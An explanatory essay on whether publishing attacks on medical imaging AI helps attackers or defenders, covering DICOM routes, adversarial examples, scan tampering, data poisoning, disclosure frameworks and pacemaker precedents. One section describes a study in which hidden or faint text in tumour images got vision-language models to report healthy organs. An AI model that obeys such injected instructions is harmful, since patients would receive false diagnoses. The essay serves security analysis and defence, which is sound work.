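# Whether publishing attacks on medical imaging AI helps attackers or defenders

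## How medical images and imaging AI are attacked, and what a published attack contains

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and other medical images, and marks or describes what it finds. Hospitals use it to point out possible tumours to radiologists or to move urgent cases up the reading queue. Someone who can change a scan, or the data used to train the software, can cause a wrong reading and so a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have demonstrated this in published papers, some of which include working code.

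People disagree about whether publishing attacks on medical imaging AI helps attackers more than it helps those who protect hospitals. Manufacturers can learn from a published attack what to repair, and other researchers can test defences against it, but fraudsters and blackmailers can also learn what works. How much the paper helps an attacker depends largely on what they must already have to use it and how much of the remaining work it saves them.

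### The path of one chest CT

When a patient has a chest CT, the scanner produces a stack of cross-sectional images in the DICOM format. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard for storing medical scans and sending them between machines. According to DICOM's own overview, almost every radiology device implements it, and billions of DICOM images are in clinical use. Each file holds the picture and a header with data such as the patient's name. There are more than 4,500 possible header fields, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020).

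The files travel from the scanner over the hospital network. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes the route in a hospital that uses AI. A router receives the scan and sends one copy to the AI system and another to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and distributes scans. The AI system analyses its copy and sends the result to the PACS, for example as circles drawn over suspicious spots, where it becomes part of the patient's record. The result can also change the scan's place in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist opens the scan and the AI result at a workstation and writes a report, which the treating doctors act on. If they choose radiotherapy, the images also travel from the PACS to the workstation where a physicist plans the treatment, as *Data Integrity of Radiology Images Over an Insecure Network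 Using AES Technique* describes.

An attacker could alter the scan at nearly any of these stops, or between them. In *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues (2020) rated how likely various threats to such a system were before any countermeasures. They rated the likelihood of data being altered, in storage or in transit, as moderate, and the likelihood of stolen login credentials and insider abuse as high. They also warned that clinicians may not notice that an image has been altered and may misread it.

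Who sees an altered scan depends on where along its route the attacker changes it. A change made before the router copies the scan reaches both the AI and the radiologist. If the attacker changes only the copy sent to the AI, the radiologist still has the true scan and may question why the AI's result doesn't match it. If the attacker changes the scan in the PACS after the AI has finished, the AI's result still reflects the true scan, but the stored image is false and will be a corrupted baseline for comparison with later scans.

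Part of a scan's route lies outside the hospital. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that scans often arrive from outside practices on an unprotected disc, and that a hospital may send them on to an AI model that another company runs. Some archives are open to the internet by mistake or neglect. *Information Hiding in the DICOM Message Service and Upper Layer Service* cites a count of 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers that anyone could reach online.

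To protect images against alteration, the DICOM standard has included encrypted transmission since 2000 and digital signatures since 2001. A digital signature is a cryptographic code that no longer matches the file if anyone changes it. Yet Eichelberg and colleagues found in 2020 that very few scanners supported either feature. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures that their other machines could not check, so manufacturers had little reason to add them.

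### The software that reads the scan

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates predictive from generative AI, and imaging software includes both. Predictive models include classifiers, which assign a scan to a category such as "nodule" or "no nodule", and detectors, which also give the location. Dikici and colleagues worked through the example of a detector for tumours that have spread to the brain. When tuned to find 90 percent of these tumours, the best-trained version still raised about nine false alarms per patient.

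Vision-language models take images and text together and generate answers in prose, so a doctor can give one a scan and ask for a description. Clusmann and colleagues tested four general-purpose models from 2024 on images of confirmed cancers. With no attack, the models missed the lesion in 17 to 41 percent of trials, depending on the model. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But ordinary error at anything like this rate helps hide an attack, because a doctor who sees a wrong output has no particular reason to suspect tampering.

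### Four families of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, often invisibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define it formally. Let $x$ be the original scan, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the model. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

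$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,\,x+\delta) \leq \epsilon$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two images are and $\epsilon$ is a limit small enough that a person should not notice. The search turns the logic of training around. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error on a scan, whereas the attack adjusts the scan to increase the model's error. An attacker who has the model's internals can calculate the change directly. One who lacks them can build the attack on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against another that the attacker cannot inspect. Either way, the attacker must be able to write to the scan before the model receives it. Only the model is deceived, since the radiologist sees what looks like the original.

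In image tampering, the attacker changes what a scan shows by adding or removing a tumour, which misleads people, software or both. The best-known demonstration is CT-GAN, a 2019 system that used a neural network to do this in CT scans and deceived both radiologists and AI screening tools. The attacker needs write access to the scan, either in the archive or on its way there, but doesn't need to know anything about the hospital's AI. The attack can work even if the hospital has no AI. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* that no attack of this sort had yet taken place outside research.

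In data poisoning, as NIST defines it, the attacker controls part of a model's training data and inserts or modifies samples. The attacker doesn't need to alter the patient's scan, and false labels can be enough. Kelly and colleagues note that a model trained on corrupted labels will give wrong results, and that the damage may come to light only when someone evaluates the model. Hospitals that let their AI keep learning give attackers another opportunity. In the most advanced arrangement that Dikici and colleagues describe, radiologists correct the AI's marks, a server collects the corrections, and the hospital periodically retrains the model on them and installs the new version. Anyone who could add false corrections to that server could influence how the model reads every later patient's scan. The radiologist would still have an authentic scan to look at, but could be misled by trusting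 the model's results.

Prompt injection works on models that take instructions in words. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will process, and the model follows it. Clusmann and colleagues placed short texts in or alongside images of tumours, telling the model to report a healthy organ, and all four models were susceptible. The attacker needs access only to the image, the accompanying text, or the connection over which the hospital sends both to an outside provider, not to the model itself. Here too, the attack deceives the model rather than a person, who would immediately see through a plainly printed instruction. Some of the test images therefore carried it in tiny or very faint letters. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) later examines the same attack in software meant to advise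 surgeons.

### What a publication can release

"Publishing an attack" can mean anything from describing it in one sentence of an abstract to releasing a program that carries it out automatically. In a hypothetical case, a university group trains a neural network to add a convincing fake rib fracture to a chest CT, which might interest someone planning insurance fraud. The table lists what the group could release, from least to most useful to a novice, assuming that each release also includes everything above it.

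| Release | What the invented group makes public | What a novice still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An abstract reporting that most radiologists in a trial took the false fracture for a real one | Nearly everything, apart from the knowledge that it can work |
| Method | A paper explaining the type of network, its training and its testing | The skill to write the program, suitable scans, computing power |
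| Code | The group's own program, untrained | Suitable scans, computing power, some experience in training networks |
| Training data | Several hundred scans with real fractures outlined by a specialist | Computing power and some experience |
| Trained weights | The file of numbers in which the network's learning is stored | Enough skill to set up the software and prepare a scan for it |
| Ready tool | A program with a window: open a scan, click on a rib, save | Only a scan, and a way to put the altered version in its place |

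The last cell applies to every row, because none of these releases gives anyone access to a hospital network. Getting in may be the harder half of an attack for an outsider. An employee with a PACS login doesn't need to break in, and neither does a patient who carries the scan from one clinic to another on a disc.

Publications do not always follow these levels of disclosure in order. A group may release weights but withhold the training scans to protect patients' privacy. For some attacks, a single disclosure covers several levels. A prompt injection is a few words of text, so a paper that prints the wording publishes both the method and something close to a ready tool. Clusmann and colleagues listed their prompts, saying that disclosure should encourage defences and make the risks of these models better known. They warned against using the prompts on real systems without authorisation.

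Researchers cannot always publish a defence while withholding the attack. The most studied protection against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which Dong and colleagues write as a problem in two layers. The inner layer is the attack, which searches for the altered scan that most increases the model's error. The outer layer adjusts the model to do well even on that scan. A hospital supplier therefore needs code that produces adversarial examples to run this defence, and so does anyone checking another group's claim that its model is robust. Dong and colleagues compared models trained in this way and put their code online.

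### Disclosure terms, and the people who can act

Whoever finds an attack has to decide how much to release and whom to tell first. Under full disclosure, the finder makes all details of the attack public at once, so that potential victims know as much as potential attackers. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker of the affected product first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Under restricted release, only vetted recipients get the details, code or tools. The last two can be combined. For example, the rib-fracture group might warn a PACS manufacturer, publish its paper six months later, and give the weights only to laboratories that build detectors.

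Security researchers developed these terms for flaws in particular products, which one company can fix with a single repair. They fit some imaging attacks better than others. Someone who finds that an archive accepts unsigned files can notify its manufacturer. A weakness that comes from how neural networks learn has no single owner, and NIST observes that the widely used learning algorithms come without proofs of security and that defences tend to be methods that merely appear to work in practice. Clusmann and colleagues similarly expect prompt injection to be hard to fix, because the model is only following the instructions in its input. Delaying publication achieves less when nobody can use the time to finish a repair.

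The defenders, meaning everyone who can reduce the risk, control different parts of the route. According to Eichelberg and colleagues, hospital security staff can, on their own, divide the network into separate zones, monitor its traffic, hire testers to attack it, and add encrypted transmission to old scanners by placing a gateway device in front of them. They can't use digital signatures unless the manufacturers of scanners and viewers build in support. Manufacturers can also fix flaws in their products, and AI developers can retrain a model or screen its inputs.

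Radiologists can compare a surprising finding with earlier scans and the patient's symptoms, and can order a repeat scan. These checks can help catch a misled model's errors, but they are weaker against good tampering, which is designed to fool the radiologist too. Regulators decide what may enter clinical use, and could make resistance to known attacks a condition of approval. The US Food and Drug Administration already treats a PACS as a medical device. Researchers working on defences need examples of attacks to build detectors and more robust models. The DICOM Standards Committee is responsible for changes to the file format. Its members include medical societies, equipment manufacturers and government agencies, according to the foreword of its *DICOM PS3.1 2026b* (2026). The committee can add protections to the standard, but most scanners still could not apply a digital signature nearly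 twenty years after DICOM introduced them.

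## What decides whether a published attack helps attackers or defenders

Hospitals do not always fix a weakness after learning about it, as the slow adoption of digital signatures shows. Attackers may also gain little from a paper if they already know the method or can't follow it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) used considerations like these to build a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research will increase or reduce misuse.

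Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and researchers who published similar models answered that secrecy doesn't make systems secure. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software flaws carry over to AI. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

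### What attackers gain

A paper gives attackers nothing new if they would have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. An attacker might work out the method alone, learn it from other attackers, or read it in another group's paper.

To use a published attack, attackers must also find the paper, understand it and supply whatever it lacks. For the hypothetical network that adds rib fractures to chest CTs, they might need scans, computing power and access to the archive. Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too. If a paper explains how a detector recognises altered scans, a forger can learn from it which traces to remove.

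Publication therefore most helps people who can apply a method but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Someone who can't run the code gains nothing, and a specialist who could have invented the method gains little. The zone's limits depend on what the researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. Ready-made code extends the zone to people with hardly any skill, and trained weights matter most to people who couldn't afford to train the model.

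In the rib-fracture case, a machine-learning engineer planning insurance fraud could probably build the network from the paper alone, so the group's code would only save her time. A clinic employee who has a PACS login but can't program would get a great deal from a ready-made tool and nothing from the paper. Because the employee also has the access the engineer lacks, releasing the tool is more dangerous than publishing the paper. Withholding code is a weaker precaution than it was in 2020, though, because AI systems that write programs have made it easier to turn a paper into working software.

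### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders would have known anyway. A publication can give defenders an idea for a defence or alert them to a weakness. The alert is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody had noticed this one. NIST's guide for hospital archives already listed altered data as a threat in 2020, so readers would learn little from another paper saying that someone could alter a scan. They would learn more from a trial measuring how often radiologists believe the altered scans.

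Once defenders know about an attack, somebody has to work on a fix, and an effective fix has to be possible. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change would remove the weakness or whether the weakness is fundamental to the system. They also ask whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detection is enough to stop or deter it.

The fix then has to reach everyone at risk. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing its code once, but locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from the key to a single door, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. By his own account, the only completely effective remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

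### Software flaws, AI research and hospitals

Based on these questions, Shevlane and Dafoe see a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws themselves, since that is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

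They expect the balance to be worse for AI research, because attackers can use AI to imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls and deal with the false alarms. Attackers can also use a public detector to improve their fakes. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, removed the articles their detector caught and found that the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them.

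Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases. Attacks on medical imaging are a useful test of their conclusion because some fixes are technical and others would change how people work.

| Weakness | Possible fix | Who has to act |
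|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one PACS product | A software patch | The manufacturer, then each hospital that uses the product |
| Scanners that don't sign their images | Signatures that scanners, archives and viewers all support | Many manufacturers, then hospitals as they update or replace equipment |
| A diagnostic model that small image changes mislead | Retraining or input checks, neither of them complete | The model's developer, on behalf of all its customers |
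| Radiologists who believe a convincing false scan | Comparison with earlier scans, repeat scans | Every radiology department, every day |

The flaw in the PACS product is an ordinary software flaw, and the unsigned images are more like the master keys. The diagnostic model doesn't quite fit Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, because its developer can fairly easily send an update to every customer at once, but nobody has a complete fix.

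Their argument works best for scans that deceive radiologists. Radiologists assume that a scan shows the patient's body, just as people on the telephone assume that a familiar voice belongs to the person they know, and they couldn't do their work if they doubted every image. Detection software would have the same trouble with false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one scan in a hundred, a hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms. But even here a technical fix could solve much of the problem. If the scanner signed each image before an attacker could reach it, the radiologist's software could reject altered copies and the radiologist could go on working as before. So we can't judge how hard an attack will be to defend against just from the fact that it involves AI.

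Software patches don't always come quickly either. In 2026, Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model had helped researchers and partners find more than 23,000 flaws in open-source software in six weeks. They had confirmed over 1,500 of the serious ones, and almost 100 had patches. Many more patches may have followed this early count, but flaws were clearly being found faster than they were fixed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* argues that such AI tools change the situation only for defenders who can handle the findings and deliver fixes, and that others mostly just learn of problems sooner. A hospital with old scanners and a small security staff may well lack that capacity.

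### When openness improves security

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain how two sayings could both be right: the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asked how much disclosure helps attackers by revealing something they would have missed, and how much it improves the defence. Disclosure is better when it mainly improves the defence, as advocates of open-source software say it does, and secrecy is better when disclosure would mainly help attackers, as publishing a map of a minefield would. The choice is hard when disclosure does a lot for both sides. When it does little for either, the information is in effect already public.

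The effect of publishing an attack depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gave the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, and later ones walk around it. People who attack a firewall or a mass-market program can easily try many times and tell each other what they learn, so secrets about these systems don't last. The same would be true of a diagnostic model that an attacker can download and test at home with one altered scan after another. Keeping its weaknesses secret would protect patients very little. An attacker who has to experiment inside a hospital's archive risks discovery with each attempt, so the hospital has more reason to keep the archive's layout secret.

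Dave Aitel, who worked in computer security, objected to Swire's comparison between physical and digital attacks. You would notice if someone stole your chair, but, as Aitel (2004) asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Similarly, a hospital that doesn't notice an altered scan learns nothing from the attack, while the attacker learns that it worked. Published research may then be the hospital's only way to find out that such attacks are possible.

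Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many separate users, when there is no way to reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to install a defence. An army can tell its own units privately and order them to install one. Hospitals are in between. They are numerous and mostly run themselves, but a manufacturer can write privately to its customers, and a regulator can set conditions for the products hospitals buy.

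Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, modelled a government's similar choice of whether to publish information useful to terrorists. They distinguished general information, which helps people discover weaknesses, from information about known weaknesses in particular targets. Publishing general information speeds up both the terrorists' search for weaknesses to attack and the government's search for weaknesses to repair. This reduces the expected damage if the government's side is sufficiently better at finding and repairing them. Terrorists who keep looking for a better target also give the government time to protect it, so they may settle for a less valuable one.

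One of their examples concerns fingerprint checks at the US border. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get past the checks by reducing the quality of their prints. The analysis also produced a remedy, scanning more fingers whenever the prints were poor, and the border programme began to adopt a version of it. Wein and Baveja could not have done this work if the government had kept the data secret.

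Shapiro and Siegel favour publishing a weakness in a particular target when terrorists probably know about it already and publicity would greatly improve the defence. Publicity can help by putting pressure on owners who would suffer only part of the harm from an attack. US power companies kept few spares for the custom-built transformers that the grid depends on, and began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had described the danger. Hospitals and manufacturers are in a similar position because patients suffer much of the harm from a false diagnosis. An alarming demonstration could lead hospitals to demand scanners that sign their images, even if it included no new defence.

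Shapiro and Siegel's case for openness depends on flaws being fixed once they are found. They had in mind a government and a large research community facing small terrorist groups. Medical imaging researchers probably far outnumber people who want to forge scans, but they can't install fixes in hospitals.

Self-interest may also influence what people decide to release. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials and industry staff, and 53 percent thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that someone then attacked. Fear of that backlash gives officials a motive to keep too much secret. Academic researchers build their careers on publications, so they are probably biased toward releasing too much.

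### The argument that attackers already know

People who publish attacks often say that attackers already have the knowledge or soon will. During the dispute over releasing GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released their version to show that a malicious person could do the same and that withholding it was futile. If this argument is right, publishing an attack helps attackers little, and anything defenders learn from it is a gain.

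Swire compared this assumption to the strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all public and private information. By analogy, attackers would already have to know every weakness worth knowing. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2004) replied that the argument requires only that attackers know enough. It also pointed out that such information circulates in public, restricted and underground markets. That leaves open whether knowledge in one market has reached the people who trade in another.

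Even the weaker claim may be true of some attackers and not others. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable ones, since a state's intelligence service may know methods that an insurance fraudster doesn't. The kind of knowledge also matters, because many people could rebuild a model from a paper but few could have had the original idea. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that disclosure sped up and widened attacks on software, which could not have happened if attackers had already known everything.

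As a rough check, Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether a casual observer could see the weakness, and whether an internet search would reveal it. Anyone can read the hazard labels on railway cars that carry chemicals, but if airport swabs missed a certain explosive, discovering this would take substantial research. By this standard, attackers can easily learn that most scans travel unsigned, but to learn which forgeries radiologists would believe, someone has to test them on radiologists.

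The claim that an attack is already widely known supports publication only if defenders know less about it than attackers do. If everyone already knows about it, defenders gain as little from the paper as attackers do. Hospitals plausibly do know less, since a fraudster goes looking for a method while a hospital's security staff have many other problems to deal with. One industry official in Shapiro and Siegel's survey made the same point about criminals and agencies short of resources.

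*Protecting Sensitive Information* accepts that the open literature already contains abundant material useful to terrorists, but still calls for more discipline in adding to it. Shevlane and Dafoe give a reason for such restraint. They say researchers should ignore the claim that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Suppose five laboratories could each release the rib-fracture tool. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve nothing, because the other four will publish. So all five publish, and fraudsters get a tool they would not have had if all five had held back.

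This is a good way to choose a common rule, but weaker as advice to a single laboratory when no such rule exists. If the other four publish regardless, the fifth prevents no fraud by not publishing and may deprive defenders of useful test material. A rule also can't undo what has already been published. And it would have to bind people who never think about medical scans, since the developers of general image generators have already released tools that can produce fake X-rays.

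The answer also depends on how the rule is worded. "Never release attack tools" and "release them only when something equivalent is already public" are both rules for the whole field, but the second brings back the consideration that Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to exclude. Their reply is strongest for a new capability that a few groups could still withhold together, and weakest for one already widely available.

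### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model shows how much turns on this disagreement. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any of the works above. Let $k$ be the share of would-be attackers who can already carry out an attack, and $a$ the share of the rest whom publication enables. Let $f$ be the extra share of hospitals that adopt a fix because of the publication, and $e$ the fraction of attacks that the fix stops where a hospital has it. Each capable attacker picks a hospital at random and tries once. Publication lowers the number of successful attacks if

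$$\bigl(k+(1-k)a\bigr)(1-fe) < k$$

The first bracket is the share of attackers who are capable after publication, and the second is the share of their attacks that still succeed. Rearranging gives the least that the defence must achieve:

$$fe > \frac{(1-k)a}{k+(1-k)a}$$

Suppose 80 of 100 would-be attackers can already carry out an attack, and publishing it enables half of the other 20. There are now 90 capable attackers. If each attacks once, the fix has to stop more than 10 of the 90 attacks, or about 11 percent, for publication to reduce successful attacks. A fix that works nine times in ten does this if about one hospital in eight adopts it. If only 10 of the 100 could carry out the attack beforehand, publication raises the number to 55, and the fix has to stop more than 45 of the 55 attacks, or about 82 percent. About 91 percent of hospitals would then have to adopt the same fix. If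 the fix worked only half the time, publication would increase successful attacks in this second case even if every hospital adopted it.

| Share already capable ($k$) | Least $fe$ if publication enables a tenth of the rest ($a=0.1$) | Least $fe$ if it enables half of the rest ($a=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The column for $a=0.1$ might describe a paper that explains only the method, and the column for $a=0.5$ might describe one that releases a ready-to-use tool. Withholding the tool makes the defenders' task much easier in every row, as long as hospitals would adopt the fix just as readily without the tool.

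Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about $k$. Suppose most of the 80 capable attackers learned the method from earlier papers. A laboratory deciding whether to publish one more paper would count those attackers and set $k$ at 0.8. Someone choosing a rule for the field before any of those papers appeared would leave those attackers out, and might set $k$ at 0.1.

The model's biggest omission is time. Attackers can use a released tool the same day, while hospitals may need years to install a fix. Suppose $k$ is 0.8, each capable attacker tries once a year, and the fix will eventually stop 30 percent of attacks but arrives everywhere only after three years. Successful attacks rise from 80 to 90 a year for three years, adding 30 in total, then fall to 63 a year. The reduction offsets those 30 extra attacks almost five years after publication. This assumes $k$ would otherwise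 have stayed the same. If attackers would soon have found the method themselves, publication does less harm, and the fix makes up for it sooner.

The model also holds the number of would-be attackers constant. Publication could deter some of them, for instance if hospitals responded by installing a detector and people feared getting caught. It could also give the idea to people who had never thought of altering a scan.

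Finally, the attackers in the model don't adapt. Shapiro and Siegel point out that protecting one target can send attackers to another. If attackers could tell which hospitals had the fix, they would choose the others, and partial adoption would hardly reduce the number of successful attacks. They could also learn to get around the fix, as forgers might learn to evade a public detector. If a fifth of hospitals adopt a fix that stops 90 percent of attacks, $fe$ is 0.18, which is enough for publication to reduce successful attacks when $k$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.5. If attackers then halve the fix's effectiveness, $fe$ drops to 0.09, and there are more successful attacks than if nobody had published.

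## Pacemakers, insulin pumps and the DICOM file format

Researchers were publishing attacks on medical devices a decade before CT-GAN appeared. Enough time has passed since the disclosures of 2008, 2016 and 2019 to see how manufacturers and regulators responded and, in the 2016 case, how many patients received the fix. The people who found the flaws differed widely in how much they released and whom they told.

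### Radio attacks on a defibrillator

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors read and adjust the device by radio, using a machine called a programmer held close to the patient's chest. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, tested a model that Medtronic had introduced in the United States in 2003. With an oscilloscope and a software radio (a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer), they decoded part of the communication between the defibrillator and its programmer.

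In the laboratory, the researchers could read the patient's name and diagnosis, which the device sent unencrypted. They could also change the settings that determine when it gives a shock, and trigger a shock directly. They found signs that an outsider could keep the device communicating indefinitely, which might drain its battery. They worked from at most several centimetres away and did not try to increase the range.

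Anyone with a programmer could already change a patient's device settings or order a shock, because the programmers tested in the study did not block unauthorised users. The study's new finding was that someone without a programmer could build a substitute from general-purpose equipment.

Halperin and colleagues deliberately left out details that would have let a reader use the article as a guide to attacking defibrillators. They also left out scenarios of how someone might attack a patient, which security papers usually include, because they considered health too sensitive and personal a subject. Readers learned that the attacks worked but would still have had to decode the radio signals themselves, which required real skill in radio engineering.

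For each weakness, the researchers proposed a remedy or at least a direction for one. They built three prototype defences that draw power from the incoming radio signal to avoid draining the implant's battery. The first sounds an alarm when someone contacts the device. To check that a patient would hear it, they buried the prototype in bacon and ground beef and measured 84 decibels at the surface. The second requires the programmer to authenticate with a secret key. The third sends a key as sound through the patient's body, so that only a receiver touching the skin can pick it up clearly.

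The researchers didn't claim that manufacturers could install these designs straight away. A defibrillator that blocks unauthorized access could endanger a patient who collapses far from home and needs help from an unfamiliar ambulance crew. Giving every hospital and ambulance the key would solve that problem, but anyone who stole it could then get into all the devices. The researchers left this problem open.

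### What Medtronic and the regulator did

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was slow to address such weaknesses publicly. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviews all 18 of the agency's safety communications on the subject up to January 2025. The earliest came in June 2013, five years after the defibrillator study. That communication advised manufacturers to avoid built-in passwords and deliver security updates promptly, long before US law imposed cybersecurity duties on them.

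In March 2019 the FDA warned that the radio link between Medtronic's implanted defibrillators, programmers and home monitors had no encryption and no way of checking who was communicating. Medtronic (2019) said it was still developing updates and that an attacker would usually have to be within six metres. Halperin and colleagues had tested a Medtronic device and warned in 2008 that longer-range radio would expose patients to more attackers. Eleven years later, Medtronic still had patients with unprotected radio links, now working at a longer range, so publishing the weakness had not been enough to get rid of it.

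In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, demonstrated an attack on his own insulin pump. He withheld the manufacturer's name at first but later identified it as Medtronic. In June 2019 the FDA warned that someone could change the settings of certain Medtronic MiniMed pumps and give a patient too much insulin or none. According to Menon, no update could remove the risk, so Medtronic recalled 11 models. While patients waited for replacements, the FDA told them to keep the pump and anything connected to it under their control, and not to share the pump's serial number.

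Replacing pumps one patient at a time is much like changing locks one building at a time after Blaze published his method for deriving master keys. The next model isn't guaranteed to be safe either, and the FDA issued another warning about a MiniMed pump system in September 2022.

### St. Jude Medical and the short-seller

In August 2016 the short-seller Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could interfere with heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Short-sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price, so they can profit from bad news about a company. The security firm MedSec had found the weaknesses using equipment it bought on eBay, and had taken them to Muddy Waters instead of St. Jude.

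According to Cardiovascular Business, the report mainly claimed that an attacker could crash some pacemakers with radio traffic, and could cause wrong pacing or shocks by misusing the Merlin@home transmitter, a bedside unit that sends data from the implant to the doctor. Patients and investors learned of the danger before St. Jude had time to prepare a fix, but Muddy Waters did not disclose the radio traffic itself, so outsiders lacked details they needed to check the claims.

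St. Jude disputed the findings and sued for defamation, but the FDA later largely settled that the flaws existed. In January 2017 the agency announced that someone could use the transmitter to gain access to a patient's implant, and St. Jude released a patch. In August the FDA confirmed that the pacemakers were vulnerable too (The Washington Times, 2017). An advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited MedSec with finding the pacemaker flaws (*Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities*, 2017).

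People still disagreed about how much danger patients had been in. Bryce Alexander and colleagues at Queen's University thought such devices could be hacked only in narrow circumstances that would be hard to reproduce and were unlikely to lead to harm, according to Cardiovascular Business's summary of their review.

MedSec's choice looks better in light of an April 2017 letter from the FDA to Abbott, which had by then bought St. Jude. The agency wrote that St. Jude had failed to take proper account of an outside security assessment from 2014. St. Jude might have mishandled a private warning from MedSec too. But MedSec could have gone only to the FDA, which had the power to press St. Jude without alarming the public. The arrangement with Muddy Waters also gave MedSec a reason to make the danger sound as bad as possible, and to publish before a fix was ready.

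The public alarm could have left patients less safe. The FDA and St. Jude told patients to keep their transmitters connected because the patch would arrive through them, but the Muddy Waters report had included a physician's letter with very different advice. A patient who responded by unplugging the transmitter would have missed the patch.

### Who took the update

On 29 August 2017 the FDA announced another update, this time to the pacemakers' firmware (the software built into them), in *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017). The update made each pacemaker check that any device trying to communicate with it was authorised. It was meant for 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and IT Pro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* reported another 280,000 in other countries. An update for the company's implanted defibrillators followed in April 2018.

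The transmitter patch and the firmware had very different outcomes. The table's figures come from Cardiovascular Business and a case report by Qian, Channels and colleagues (2022), which Elsevier summarised in *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks*.

| Update | How patients got it | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter patch | Automatically, over the network | Nearly 100% of transmitters in active use |
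| Pacemaker firmware, study of 10,854 patients | At a clinic | About 25% |
| Pacemaker firmware, Canadian study of 155 patients | At a clinic | 3.9% |
| Firmware in all eligible Abbott devices, as reported in January 2022 | At a clinic | 24% |

The firmware took three minutes to install, but the device could lose its settings or, in about 0.003 percent of cases, malfunction irreversibly. If all 465,000 American patients had taken the update, about 14 pacemakers would have failed in this way. Doctors had to weigh these risks against an attack that nobody was known to have carried out. Stephanie Domas, a medical security engineer, told Fox Business, in *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, that doctors had never really faced such a decision. For a patient with no likely enemies, declining the update may have been reasonable.

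With a quarter of devices updated, even perfect firmware would stop only a quarter of attacks on randomly chosen patients. The transmitter patch could stop nearly all attacks that relied on the flaws it fixed. The main difference was that the company could install the patch without asking anyone to visit a clinic.

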